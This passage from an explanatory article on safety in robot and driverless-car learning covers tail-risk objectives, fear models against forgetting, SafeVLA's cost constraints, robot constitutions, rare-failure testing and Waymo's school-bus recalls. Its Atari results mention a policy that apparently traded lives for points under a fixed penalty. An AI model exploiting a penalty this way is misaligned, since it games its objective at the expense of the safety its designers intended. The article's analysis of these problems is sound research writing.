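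An obvious extension is to tell the policy how much budget remains and compute the best action for every possible budget. This can give the wrong answer because it lets the robot adapt to the adversary's plan, when the adversary is supposed to adapt to the robot's. Suppose the runs without a choice return 80 instead of 0, and q = 0.5. Measured over all runs, gambling has a CVaR of (0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 80)/0.5 = 68, and the certain option has a CVaR of 60. When the best action is computed separately for each budget, the adversary does best by leaving a budget that corresponds to q = 0.4 at the choice, where both options are worth 60. The calculated value is then 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 72, which no policy can achieve. Since the two options tie, the robot may take the certain one and get a CVaR of 60 instead of 68.

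Methods that score whole runs, such as the standard CVaR policy gradient and return capping, avoid the reversal because they always evaluate a run from its start. In the original example, the correct cap is 60, the VaR of the best policy. The certain option then scores 60 and the gamble scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, both at the start and at the choice. Mead and colleagues also give the policy the total reward collected so far as an input, since the best action can depend on it. If the robot had already collected 40, even the gamble's bad outcome would bring the total to 60, so the robot would no longer have a reason to avoid the gamble.

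Lim and Malik proposed changing distributional methods to target static CVaR, but according to Mead and colleagues, later tests found that the changed version performed poorly compared with policy gradients. Designers therefore have to choose between algorithms that evaluate whole runs, which have the right objective but can waste most of their data, and algorithms that evaluate each step, which use data more efficiently but may optimize a different objective from the intended one.

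### Forgetting a danger

A policy that has learned to avoid a disaster stops producing examples of it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe how the disaster can then recur. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which predict the return of each available action so that the robot can take the one with the highest prediction. A DQN usually trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent steps where new steps replace old ones. If the buffer holds 100,000 steps and a disaster happens once in a million steps, it contains no disaster about 90% of the time.

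Each update fits the network to the steps in the buffer, but also shifts its predictions for situations that are no longer there. Those predictions can drift until the network rates the dangerous action highly again. The policy then has another disaster, relearns the danger, and the cycle repeats. Keeping every step forever would not solve the problem, because disasters would still become a vanishing share of the data. Once the last collision has left the buffer, neither a very large collision penalty nor a small q helps, because both affect training only through collisions still in the data.

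To show the effect, Lipton and colleagues built a simple game called *Adventure Seeker*. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and moves left or right at each turn. The reward is higher further up, but the player falls off if it goes past either end. The best strategy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it came to move right everywhere and fell off the hill. It probably erred in that direction because the reward rises to the right, and a network without recent examples of the edge can predict that going higher is always better. The DQN also kept failing at a steady rate in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced.

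*Trial without Error* (2017) provides evidence that continued learning causes these relapses. After a policy had mastered the video game Pong, its probability of taking an action labelled catastrophic still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Making the policy deterministic did not lower the rate of catastrophic attempts. The rate fell only when the experimenters set the learning rate to zero, which stops the network from changing.

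Designers can therefore prevent further forgetting by freezing a policy before they deploy it, but a copy frozen at a bad moment would keep the 0.3 probability permanently. A good safety record over all of training is weak evidence that the final copy is safe, so designers need to test the copy they will use.

### A separate memory for disasters

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a state will lead to a disaster within a set number of steps. Whenever a disaster happens, the algorithm stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that run in a safe buffer. It never deletes the dangerous states, which take up little memory because disasters are rare. The fear model trains on batches drawn equally from the two buffers.

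The DQN then trains towards

reward + best predicted return from the next state − λF(next state),

where F is the fear model's prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty (discounting omitted). The penalty still applies when the replay buffer contains no disasters. Because of the equal batches, F is much higher than the true probability of disaster. A state that makes up the same share of both buffers gets a prediction of about 0.5, however rare disasters are. This exaggerates rare dangers, much as a small q does.

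In *Adventure Seeker*, with k = 5 and λ = 40, all the policies with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, at a small k, the fear model sometimes warned only in the last five moves, too late for the cart to recover. With k = 20, the policy could correct its course in time. Lipton and colleagues also tried training the DQN more often on stored disasters, without a fear model, and found no improvement. They conclude that the policy needs to learn about the dangerous states before a disaster as well as the disaster itself.

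The results on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a disaster, were mixed:

| Game | Reward with the fear model | Disasters with the fear model |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | higher | about the same |
| Asteroids | higher | fewer |
| Freeway | learned quickly, while the plain DQN never scored | greatly improved overall, according to the paper |

In Seaquest, the policy collected more reward without becoming safer. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade lives for points. A fixed penalty allows this whenever the points gained are worth more than the penalty.

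They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a danger state at most a fraction ε of the time, training with an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.005. The guarantee is of little use where good performance requires staying close to danger. The rally car is fastest near the speed at which it rolls over, so ε would be large and the penalty could make the car much slower.

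The fear model is a learned collision penalty that applies before the collision. Designers must choose λ and k and recognise a disaster after it happens, but they don't have to describe the behaviour that leads to it. They could combine the fear model with a tail-risk objective.

### Whether robots still forget

These experiments used games and toy problems from almost a decade ago, so they do not show how often robots forget dangers under the training methods of 2025 and 2026. Some newer methods have features that should help. GIGAFLOW's reckless drivers keep causing dangerous situations after the policy has learned to drive well, which keeps examples of danger in the data. RACER's critics may give different estimates for a state that has disappeared from the data, which would lower that state's CVaR, but they could also all forget the danger in the same way. Neither project tested directly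 for forgetting.

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) uses simulations to measure how useful such a memory could be. It models bodies and robots that wear out at a rate they cannot know in advance and receive a pain-like signal that rises while they do harmful work. In the knee simulations, floor layers who worked at full effort ended their careers at an average age of 55.2. Those who felt the signal and remembered which work caused it continued to 59.6. Without memory beyond the current day, they worked only about one year longer than those at full effort, because the signal faded when they stopped the harmful work and they then went back to it.

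Memory did not always help. A simulated care robot served 323 months when it could read the signal and 51 months when it couldn't, but remembering the signal shortened its service by 34 months. Maass chose the forgetting rate in these simulations, and the networks do not learn during a robot's working life. The results therefore show how much remembering harm can help, but not whether a trained robot would forget it.

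## Household robots and hazards that are hard to score

The fear model could learn about disasters because the game recorded each one. Simulators detect falls and collisions just as easily. In a home, though, a robot can leave a pan on a hot stove or hand someone a knife blade-first without colliding with anything. A training program that checks only for collisions would record both as safe.

Researchers increasingly control household robots with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that can make a humanoid robot walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a particular bin on a shelf. Because people can ask such a robot for almost anything, its designers cannot list every task in advance, let alone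 every hazard.

*IS-Bench* (2025) is a test of simulated household tasks, with 161 scenarios and 388 risks. It checks whether the robot took the right precaution before or after a risky action, instead of watching for contact. *EMBGuard* (2026), which uses the same scenarios, gives the example of a robot about to wipe a sink that has an electric blender in it. The danger there arises during the wiping, whereas a stove left on may do no harm until long after the task has ended.

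### Five costs written by researchers

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model with a constraint on expected cost. They started from SPOC, a model that had learned to find and fetch objects by imitating expert runs in simulated homes. SPOC chooses one of 20 actions at each step, such as moving 20 cm or rotating the gripper by 10 degrees.

To draw out unsafe behaviour, they used 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 object models, with plenty of narrow corners, crowded surfaces and badly balanced objects. They then defined five hazards themselves and wrote a program to detect each one:

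| Hazard | What adds a cost of 1 |
|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined space |
| Blind spot | A collision with something the robot saw earlier but cannot see now |
| Fragile collection | Contact that disturbs an object in a dense cluster |
| Critical point | Disturbing an object that was already unstable |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching and disturbing an object on a list of dangerous items |

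The list includes gas, handsaws and grenades. To find unstable objects, the simulator gives every object a tiny push, measures how far it moves, and puts it back, which nobody could do in a real kitchen.

Each of the five costs applies only when there is a collision, a contact or a disturbed object, so a pan left on the stove adds no cost. The written definition of dangerous equipment also forbids any interaction with an active stovetop, so a robot that reached out to switch one off might incur a cost. The benchmark's three tasks are finding an object, picking one up, and doing both in sequence. None involves cooking or handing anything to a person, so the costs suit the benchmark better than they would a home.

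Zhang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to both a bumped door and a fallen knife. They acknowledge that real robots would need costs weighted by severity, but say they kept the costs binary because severity depends so much on context.

### A limit set by an unsafe policy

The limit on average cost was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same starting model for task success alone. On the navigation task, FLaRe's cost settled at about 11.6 per run, so the limit was 2.3.

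The Lagrange multiplier λ that enforces the limit starts at 0.001 and has a step size of 0.035. If a policy's cost is 12 per run, λ rises by about 0.34 per update, and after three updates cost has about as much weight as the reward. In the navigation task, the average cost usually fell below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps, and task success kept improving after that.

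A limit chosen this way depends on how badly another policy behaves, not on what a household would accept. FLaRe averaged 43 violations per run on the fetching task, so a limit of one fifth of that still allows eight or nine, although many of these may be repeated bumps against the same wall.

The training procedure also applies one multiplier to the sum of all five costs, so it can reduce one hazard while increasing another. In a breakdown by hazard, the cost of corners fell from 7.79 per run under FLaRe to 0.54 under SafeVLA, while the cost of dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. If the breakdown covers the usual 200 test runs, that rise is from 4 violations to 13, which one or two bad runs could explain. SafeVLA improved on all five hazards only in comparison with the original SPOC model, though Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five.

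### Safer runs without less success

The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run in homes that the policies had not seen in training:

| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with the costs as a penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |

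SafeVLA cut the total cost over the three tasks by 83.58% compared with FLaRe. Its success rate was about three percentage points higher on average (the published 3.85% is a relative increase). In a separate test with several fixed penalties, none that met the cost limit matched the success rate of the adjustable multiplier, which agrees with what Ramirez and colleagues found for their classifier.

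Constraining expected cost can leave rare disasters in place, but SafeVLA's worst runs improved as well. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a cost above 10 and that the cost of its worst run was a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. These figures probably describe the navigation task, because a maximum of 10 is hard to reconcile with the average of 8.1 for fetching. The cost counts violations without weighting them by severity, so in FLaRe's worst runs the robot may mostly have been stuck in a corner, repeatedly driving into the wall.

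The training scenes mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with the same constraint in simple one-room homes without the five hazards, its cost on the navigation task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Its success rate also dropped, to 64.5%, so some of the difference may come from less practice at finding its way between rooms. But the costs were defined the same way in both cases, and a policy learns little from a cost that is seldom triggered.

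### Unfamiliar rooms and unfamiliar hazards

Zhang and colleagues next changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test homes. The navigation cost rose from 1.9 to 2.9 on average, still far below FLaRe's cost in unaltered homes. New wall and floor colours nearly doubled the cost of fetching, to 15.3. (The paper gives the unaltered fetching cost as 8.084 in one place and 8.984 in another. Only 8.084 reproduces the 83.58%.)

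In a separate set of 81 types of scene, including shops and hospitals, SafeVLA's cost averaged 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe, but both succeeded on fewer than 40% of tasks. SafeVLA's lower cost may come partly from doing less. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robot tasks that were almost impossible, SafeVLA often stopped moving after a short search and had an average cost of 2.2, while FLaRe kept going and averaged 71.7. Stopping is a sensible response to an impossible task, unless the robot is holding something dangerous, such as a hot pan.

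The SafeVLA paper also tests whether the method avoids hazards that have no cost of their own. GPT-4 looked through records of the robots' behaviour and proposed five new categories, such as getting stuck in doorways and hitting walls. SafeVLA's cost in these categories was 0.53 per run, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. But the five original costs had already flagged 95% to 100% of the same events. The new categories are mostly other names for behaviour that training had penalised, so the test provides little evidence about a hazard like the stove.

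There is little evidence from real robots. Zhang and colleagues ran a policy on a two-armed robot for the pick-up task and published videos of the robot avoiding obstacles, but they published no success rates or violation counts.

### Rules in words

Google DeepMind has taken a different approach, in which designers write a set of safety rules, called a robot constitution, and a language model applies them. A short rule such as "Offer a knife by its handle" covers a hazard that none of SafeVLA's five programs would detect.

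*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses models to generate most of its material. The models start from photographs of real scenes and hospital injury reports, then describe dangerous situations and write rules that would prevent them. Merging similar rules gives a shorter constitution. An automatic process then adds missing exceptions and conditions to rules that are too blunt.

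*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* also introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. Its main score is how often a model agrees with people about whether an action is desirable. The best score with a generated constitution is 84.3%, averaged across a normal mode and an adversarial one. In normal mode, the model scores 87.7% with the constitution and 83.6% with none. The constitution therefore removed about a quarter of the disagreements, and most of the agreement came from the model's general knowledge.

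A rule works only if the model interprets it correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a model classified a banana as fragile. A robot with a rule against handling fragile things might then fail to clear the breakfast table. A model might also make the opposite mistake and classify a wine glass as sturdy.

### What the ASIMOV scores measure

The second version of the benchmark, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, has three parts.

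The first consists of 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Models choose the most likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action. The three strongest models tested, all from 2025, averaged 92.3% on the type of injury. The top scores on questions about actions were lower, at 74% for the effect of the action and 66% for the severity of the injury still likely afterwards. A robot depends more on judging actions than on identifying injuries, because it has to predict the results of its own movements.

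The next part has 287 short generated videos. For each one, the model must judge the danger and find the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed that moment within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower in video than in text.

The last part tests rules about the robot's own body. A model reads, for example, that it cannot lift more than 20 kg, looks at a picture, and points to the objects it may lift. It breaks the rule if any of its points lands on a forbidden object. Across 164 pictures, the models broke the rule between 38.6% and 75% of the time. (A model that never pointed at anything would score a perfect 0%, so this measure needs a check on usefulness alongside it.)

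Five people labelled each written scenario and each video, and Jindal and colleagues removed those on which the labellers disagreed. This makes the answers reliable but leaves out ambiguous cases, where a robot would most need judgement. The benchmark also tests answers to questions rather than actions, so a model can answer correctly that a knife should be handed over handle first and still direct a robot arm to present the blade.

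Parada describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, a newer DeepMind model that plans tasks and supervises the VLA model, as the company's safest yet at following safety constraints. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether such a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores for either claim. DeepMind combines worded rules with other safeguards, and its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover.

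### A detector or an interpreter

SafeVLA needs people to write a detector for every hazard, and its detectors use information that only a simulator has, such as the exact position of every object. A constitution requires people to check that a model interprets the rules as they intended. Rules are much easier to extend, since adding the stove takes a sentence instead of a program and thousands of simulated kitchens. A missing detector leaves the robot free to do harm every time, while a misread rule can cause either harm or a pointless refusal, and it may be hard to predict which.

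The difference narrows when designers want to train a model on the rules. Jindal and colleagues improved a model's obedience with only 200 labelled pictures, but people still had to mark what counted as breaking the rule, even though it was written in words. The model first imitated worked examples of checking each object against the rule. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for pointing inside a box that marked a forbidden object. It had the lowest violation rate of any model they compared.

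*ShieldVLA* (2026) automates that marking for robot movement. A vision-language model scores the safety of a scene against a written rubric, and those scores replace manual cost labels in training. Its abstract reports 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA on average over five benchmarks, and a success rate 0.13 higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA model using costs predicted by a video model that forecasts what will happen next. In principle, such scorers could detect a blade pointing at someone's hand. They would miss any hazard the scoring model fails to recognise, and the 2025 results on actions and video suggest that it could miss many hazards.

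### Why extra weight on the tail cannot help with an unrecorded harm

CVaR is calculated only from returns, so two runs with the same return count as equally good, even if one ends with the stove on.

Suppose a cooking robot earns 10 for serving an egg, and switching off the stove takes a few seconds and reduces the return to 9.9. The run ends when the egg is on the plate, so a later fire does not lower the return. Leaving the stove on then has a CVaR of 10 and switching it off has 9.9, whatever the value of q. Training on the worst 5% or even the worst 0.001% of runs therefore wrongly favours leaving the stove on, as training on the mean does. The worst-case reading of CVaR does not change this, since modelling errors can make a recorded outcome more likely but cannot lower its score.

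Tail-risk objectives can help prevent a harm that the reward registers only occasionally. If a scoring model detects 1% of the stoves left on and subtracts 5 each time, the mean return for leaving the stove on is 9.95, still higher than the 9.9 for switching it off. At q = 0.05, the CVaR of leaving it on is 10 − (0.01/0.05) × 5 = 9, so the robot switches the stove off. But the objective amplifies false alarms just as much. If the scorer also subtracts 5 on 1% of the runs in which the robot reaches for the knob, because it misclassifies this as touching dangerous equipment, switching off has a CVaR of 8.9 and the robot leaves the stove on again.

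*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tested four models and found that they completed the task unsafely on 6% to 12% of runs. A reward for task success alone scores those runs as highly as safe successes, so they would not appear in the low-reward tail.

Zhang and colleagues name CVaR as a direction for future work on SafeVLA. A limited search found no work up to October 2026 that trains a VLA model with CVaR or another tail-risk objective. The closest work is on other generative models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to a learned reward model's scores for written responses. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies CVaR to flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming random noise, and needs about as much computation as ordinary training on the mean. Some VLA models produce their movements with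 flow models, so the technique might transfer, although that paper mostly uses it to favour the best outcomes in a search for novel designs.

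## Rare failures that ordinary testing misses

Testing can't reveal a harm that no program records, such as a stove left on. It can also miss a rare failure that a program would have recorded, because the failure didn't happen during the test.

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. So N runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Zeng and Dixit's walking robot never failed on flat ground, but 15 successful trials of a policy are still compatible with a failure rate of 18%.

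Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Their benchmark, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports it, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic, dividing 3 by that rate, test cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million. The distance required without a death changes only mildly with the benchmark, from 250 million miles at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles to 300 million at 1.0.

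Kalra and Paddock expected the test fleets of their day to need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required miles. Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to the regulator's figures in The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus* (2025). At that pace, 275 million miles takes a little over two and a half years.

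But the bound applies to one policy, and companies replace their software much more often than that. A release that stays on the road for seven weeks covers 14 million miles. Even if no one dies, engineers can only conclude that the death rate is below 21 per 100 million miles, about twenty times the human benchmark. To claim a lower rate, they have to argue that the miles driven by earlier versions still count as evidence for the current one.

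### Searching for failures with weaker versions of the policy

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to find rare failures with less testing. They tested a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell while trying to stand. After about 300,000 training runs, the typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs. Random testing for another 300,000 runs would have a 6.5% chance of missing this failure, and testing for 30,000 runs would have a 76% chance.

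The remedy is a failure predictor, a network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions, which are the shape of the track for the car and the initial joint positions for the humanoid. The final policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records from earlier in training, when the policy failed more often. The predictor also receives the stage of training that each record came from. To search for a failure, the algorithm draws many starting conditions at random, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the policy fails.

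They tested five policies on each task. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure, with the range in brackets:

| Search method | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

Random testing would take 77 hours on average to make the typical humanoid fall. The guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

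Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starts that had caused falls in training. The typical humanoid took about 10,000 of these runs to fall. One of the five had learned to handle all of the old starts, but its policy could still fall from others.

The predictor works because it only has to rank the starting conditions. Suppose the probability of failure is g × h, where g depends on the difficulty of the start and h on the weakness of the policy. A policy from early in training that falls once in 100 runs provides 1,100 times as many examples of hard starts as the final policy. The predictor can learn g from those examples, and even a large error in h doesn't change the ranking.

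This assumes that the final policy fails in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if it doesn't. For example, a car that drove slowly throughout early training never skidded at high speed, so a predictor trained on its records has no examples showing that fast bends are dangerous.

### Correcting for the extra danger

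Testers who search for failures deliberately choose bad starting conditions, so finding a failure doesn't show how often failures normally happen. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by its starting condition's normal frequency divided by that condition's frequency in the test. Greenberg and colleagues used the same correction in training.

Uesato and colleagues proved that the most efficient test picks each starting condition in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability. Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail once in 100 runs, while the other 99% fail once in a million. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.001, so about half of the test runs should begin from hard starts. In 10,000 runs, the tester would see about 50 failures from hard starts. Each counts as about 1/50 of a failure, because the test uses hard starts about 50 times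 as often as they normally occur. The weighted total is about one failure in 10,000 runs, which matches the true rate. An ordinary test of the same length would see about one failure on average, and often none.

The correction is right on average even if the predictor is wrong, but a single test can still mislead. Suppose another 1% of starts also fail once in 100 runs, but the predictor rates them as safe. These starts double the true failure rate. Only about 50 of the 10,000 test runs begin from them, and there is a 60% chance that none of those runs fails. In that case, the tester would report about half the true rate.

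In the experiments, getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time took 750 guided runs instead of 11,000 random ones for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate requires covering every kind of failure.

The researchers also tried to find the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so a tester could only have chosen among those 36 at random. The guided test found a policy more than three times as reliable as one chosen that way.

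*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous measure of safety, such as the smallest gap between two cars, and estimates how often it falls below a threshold. Unlike a record of whether each test failed, a continuous measure lets near misses guide the search for failures. This helps only if near misses lead the search towards accidents, which Mobileye doubts for the hardest cases.

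### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events hinders both training and testing for the same reason. So many things vary on a road, from the weather to each driver's behaviour, that almost all driving data contain no information about these events. They call this the curse of rarity. It gets worse as a car improves, as does the shortage of accidents in Mobileye's argument.

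Their theorem concerns the noise in training. Let P be the share of the data that contains a critical event, and assume that the remaining data push the policy in random directions that cancel out on average. An algorithm could then ignore the uneventful data without changing its average update. If the individual updates are about equally large in both kinds of data, using everything makes the variance at least 1/P times as large. At P = one in a million, that is a factor of a million. (Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as the logarithm of 1/P, so the variance simply grows in proportion to 1/P.)

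Removing the uneventful data gets rid of this noise but not the noise in Mobileye's argument, which came from the accidents themselves and their huge penalty. In the simplest case, with a million runs and P at one in a million, removing that data cuts the standard error from about 1,000 times the size of the correct update to about the size of the update itself. However, the remaining data still contain only about one critical event.

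Liu and Feng therefore first propose using rare-event data better and collecting or generating more of it. GIGAFLOW similarly discarded uneventful steps and kept reckless drivers on the road. Liu and Feng also hope that models will generalise better, since people learn to drive in under 100 hours, and that formal safety rules or roadside sensors will make dangerous events less frequent.

Importance sampling also suffers from the curse when a test involves many decisions. Suppose another driver makes 50 decisions, and the test raises the chance of an aggressive manoeuvre at each one from the normal 1% to 10%. To correct for this, each aggressive choice multiplies the run's weight by 0.1 and each ordinary choice multiplies it by 1.1. A typical run has five aggressive choices, while one run in 200 has none and gets a weight 160,000 times as large. A single accident in such a run would dominate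 the estimate. Liu and Feng report that this kind of variance has limited many methods to short scenes with few vehicles.

Their own approach, dense reinforcement learning, trains the other vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres and learns only from safety-critical moments. If a test alters behaviour only at such moments, far fewer factors enter each weight. But identifying those moments is itself a rare-event problem. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that existing predictors tend to be too cautious or overlook real danger. If one moment in a million leads to an accident, a predictor that catches every one but wrongly flags one safe moment in a thousand raises 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Bai and Yang's team trains its predictor in stages, with a higher share of critical events in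 the data at each stage.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A failure on public roads in 2025 shows how a new software release can break behaviour that earlier versions got right. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. On 22 September, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped briefly at a stationary school bus, then turned in front of it and drove down its left side while children were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason.

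Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December, why its cars would stop or slow for a school bus, then drive on before the bus had switched off its signals. Waymo had designed the system to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

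A predictor trained on earlier versions would miss this kind of failure. The older software had the same feature but, according to Waymo, never failed this way, so its records would have contained no examples.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over moving out of the way. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

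The violations continued, and by 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19. Five of them came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November that updates were in place, according to a letter from the district's lawyer quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, but that cannot explain the twentieth violation, on 1 December, which CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported. The district's police chief said that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reported that the district had counted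 23 violations by late January.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary and come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator.

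NHTSA had asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. The district says Waymo refused to stop. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

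Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between the update's completion and the query. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than 70%. The actual total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post summarising the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A lack of citations is also weaker evidence that the fix worked than a lack of violations would be, because Austin's count comes from cameras on its buses, and a violation produces no citation if no camera records it and no police officer sees it.

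Waymo told CBS News that its cars had a fifth as many injury-related crashes as human drivers. That overall figure can be accurate even if the cars handle a rare situation badly, such as meeting a school bus, because those encounters are a tiny part of their driving.

Measuring behaviour around school buses separately also takes time. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars meet thousands of stopped or moving school buses every week. If we assume 3,000 relevant encounters a week, Waymo would need ten weeks without a violation to show that the violation rate was below one in 10,000. Waymo began installing the update six days after deciding to deploy it. The recall report says that validation was successful but doesn't describe how Waymo carried it out.

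It is unclear from the records whether Waymo's system learned the behaviour or was programmed with it. Networks often learn to predict other road users' intentions from data, and avoiding priority vehicles sounds like a hand-written rule, but neither is confirmed in the recall report. Nothing in the report indicates that Waymo trained the system with a tail-risk objective, so the case shows how hard rare situations are to handle but does not test such objectives. A tail-risk objective could have discouraged the behaviour only if the training included stopped buses, reproduced the mistaken predictions and scored driving past a bus as a bad outcome.

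Waymo has since recalled its software over failures in other unusual situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter motorway construction zones at speed, partly because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. As with the buses, the software put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one in a rare situation.

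### Why a predicted tail is not a test result

A policy trained on a tail-risk objective comes with a distributional critic that predicts its worst returns. The critic is trained on the same runs as the policy, so its prediction is not a measured failure rate, though designers may be tempted to present it as one. After 10,000 runs of a manoeuvre without a crash, the critic may predict a crash probability of zero, or of one in a million, but the runs only show that the probability is probably below three in 10,000. Any more precise figure depends on how the network generalises, which nobody has checked.

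Training also tends to steer the policy toward manoeuvres whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 manoeuvres, each with a true crash rate of 1%, and the critic is trained on 100 runs of each. By luck, about 37 of them will have no crashes in the data. The critic rates those as the safest, so the policy learns to choose them, and its predicted crash rate is zero while its true rate is still 1%. A small q makes this worse if it pushes the policy further toward manoeuvres without recorded crashes. An ensemble of critics helps only where the critics disagree.

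*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a similar problem even when the forecast comes from a separate evaluation. The forecasting method it examines scores each test task by how close the system came to failure, fits a line to the highest scores, and extends the line to rarer tasks. If one task in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 6. Like the extreme-value estimate for trading losses, this method needs no actual disasters in the data. But if one task in 100,000 contains a new kind of trap and scores 20, a test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly miss it, and a million tasks in use will include about ten such traps.

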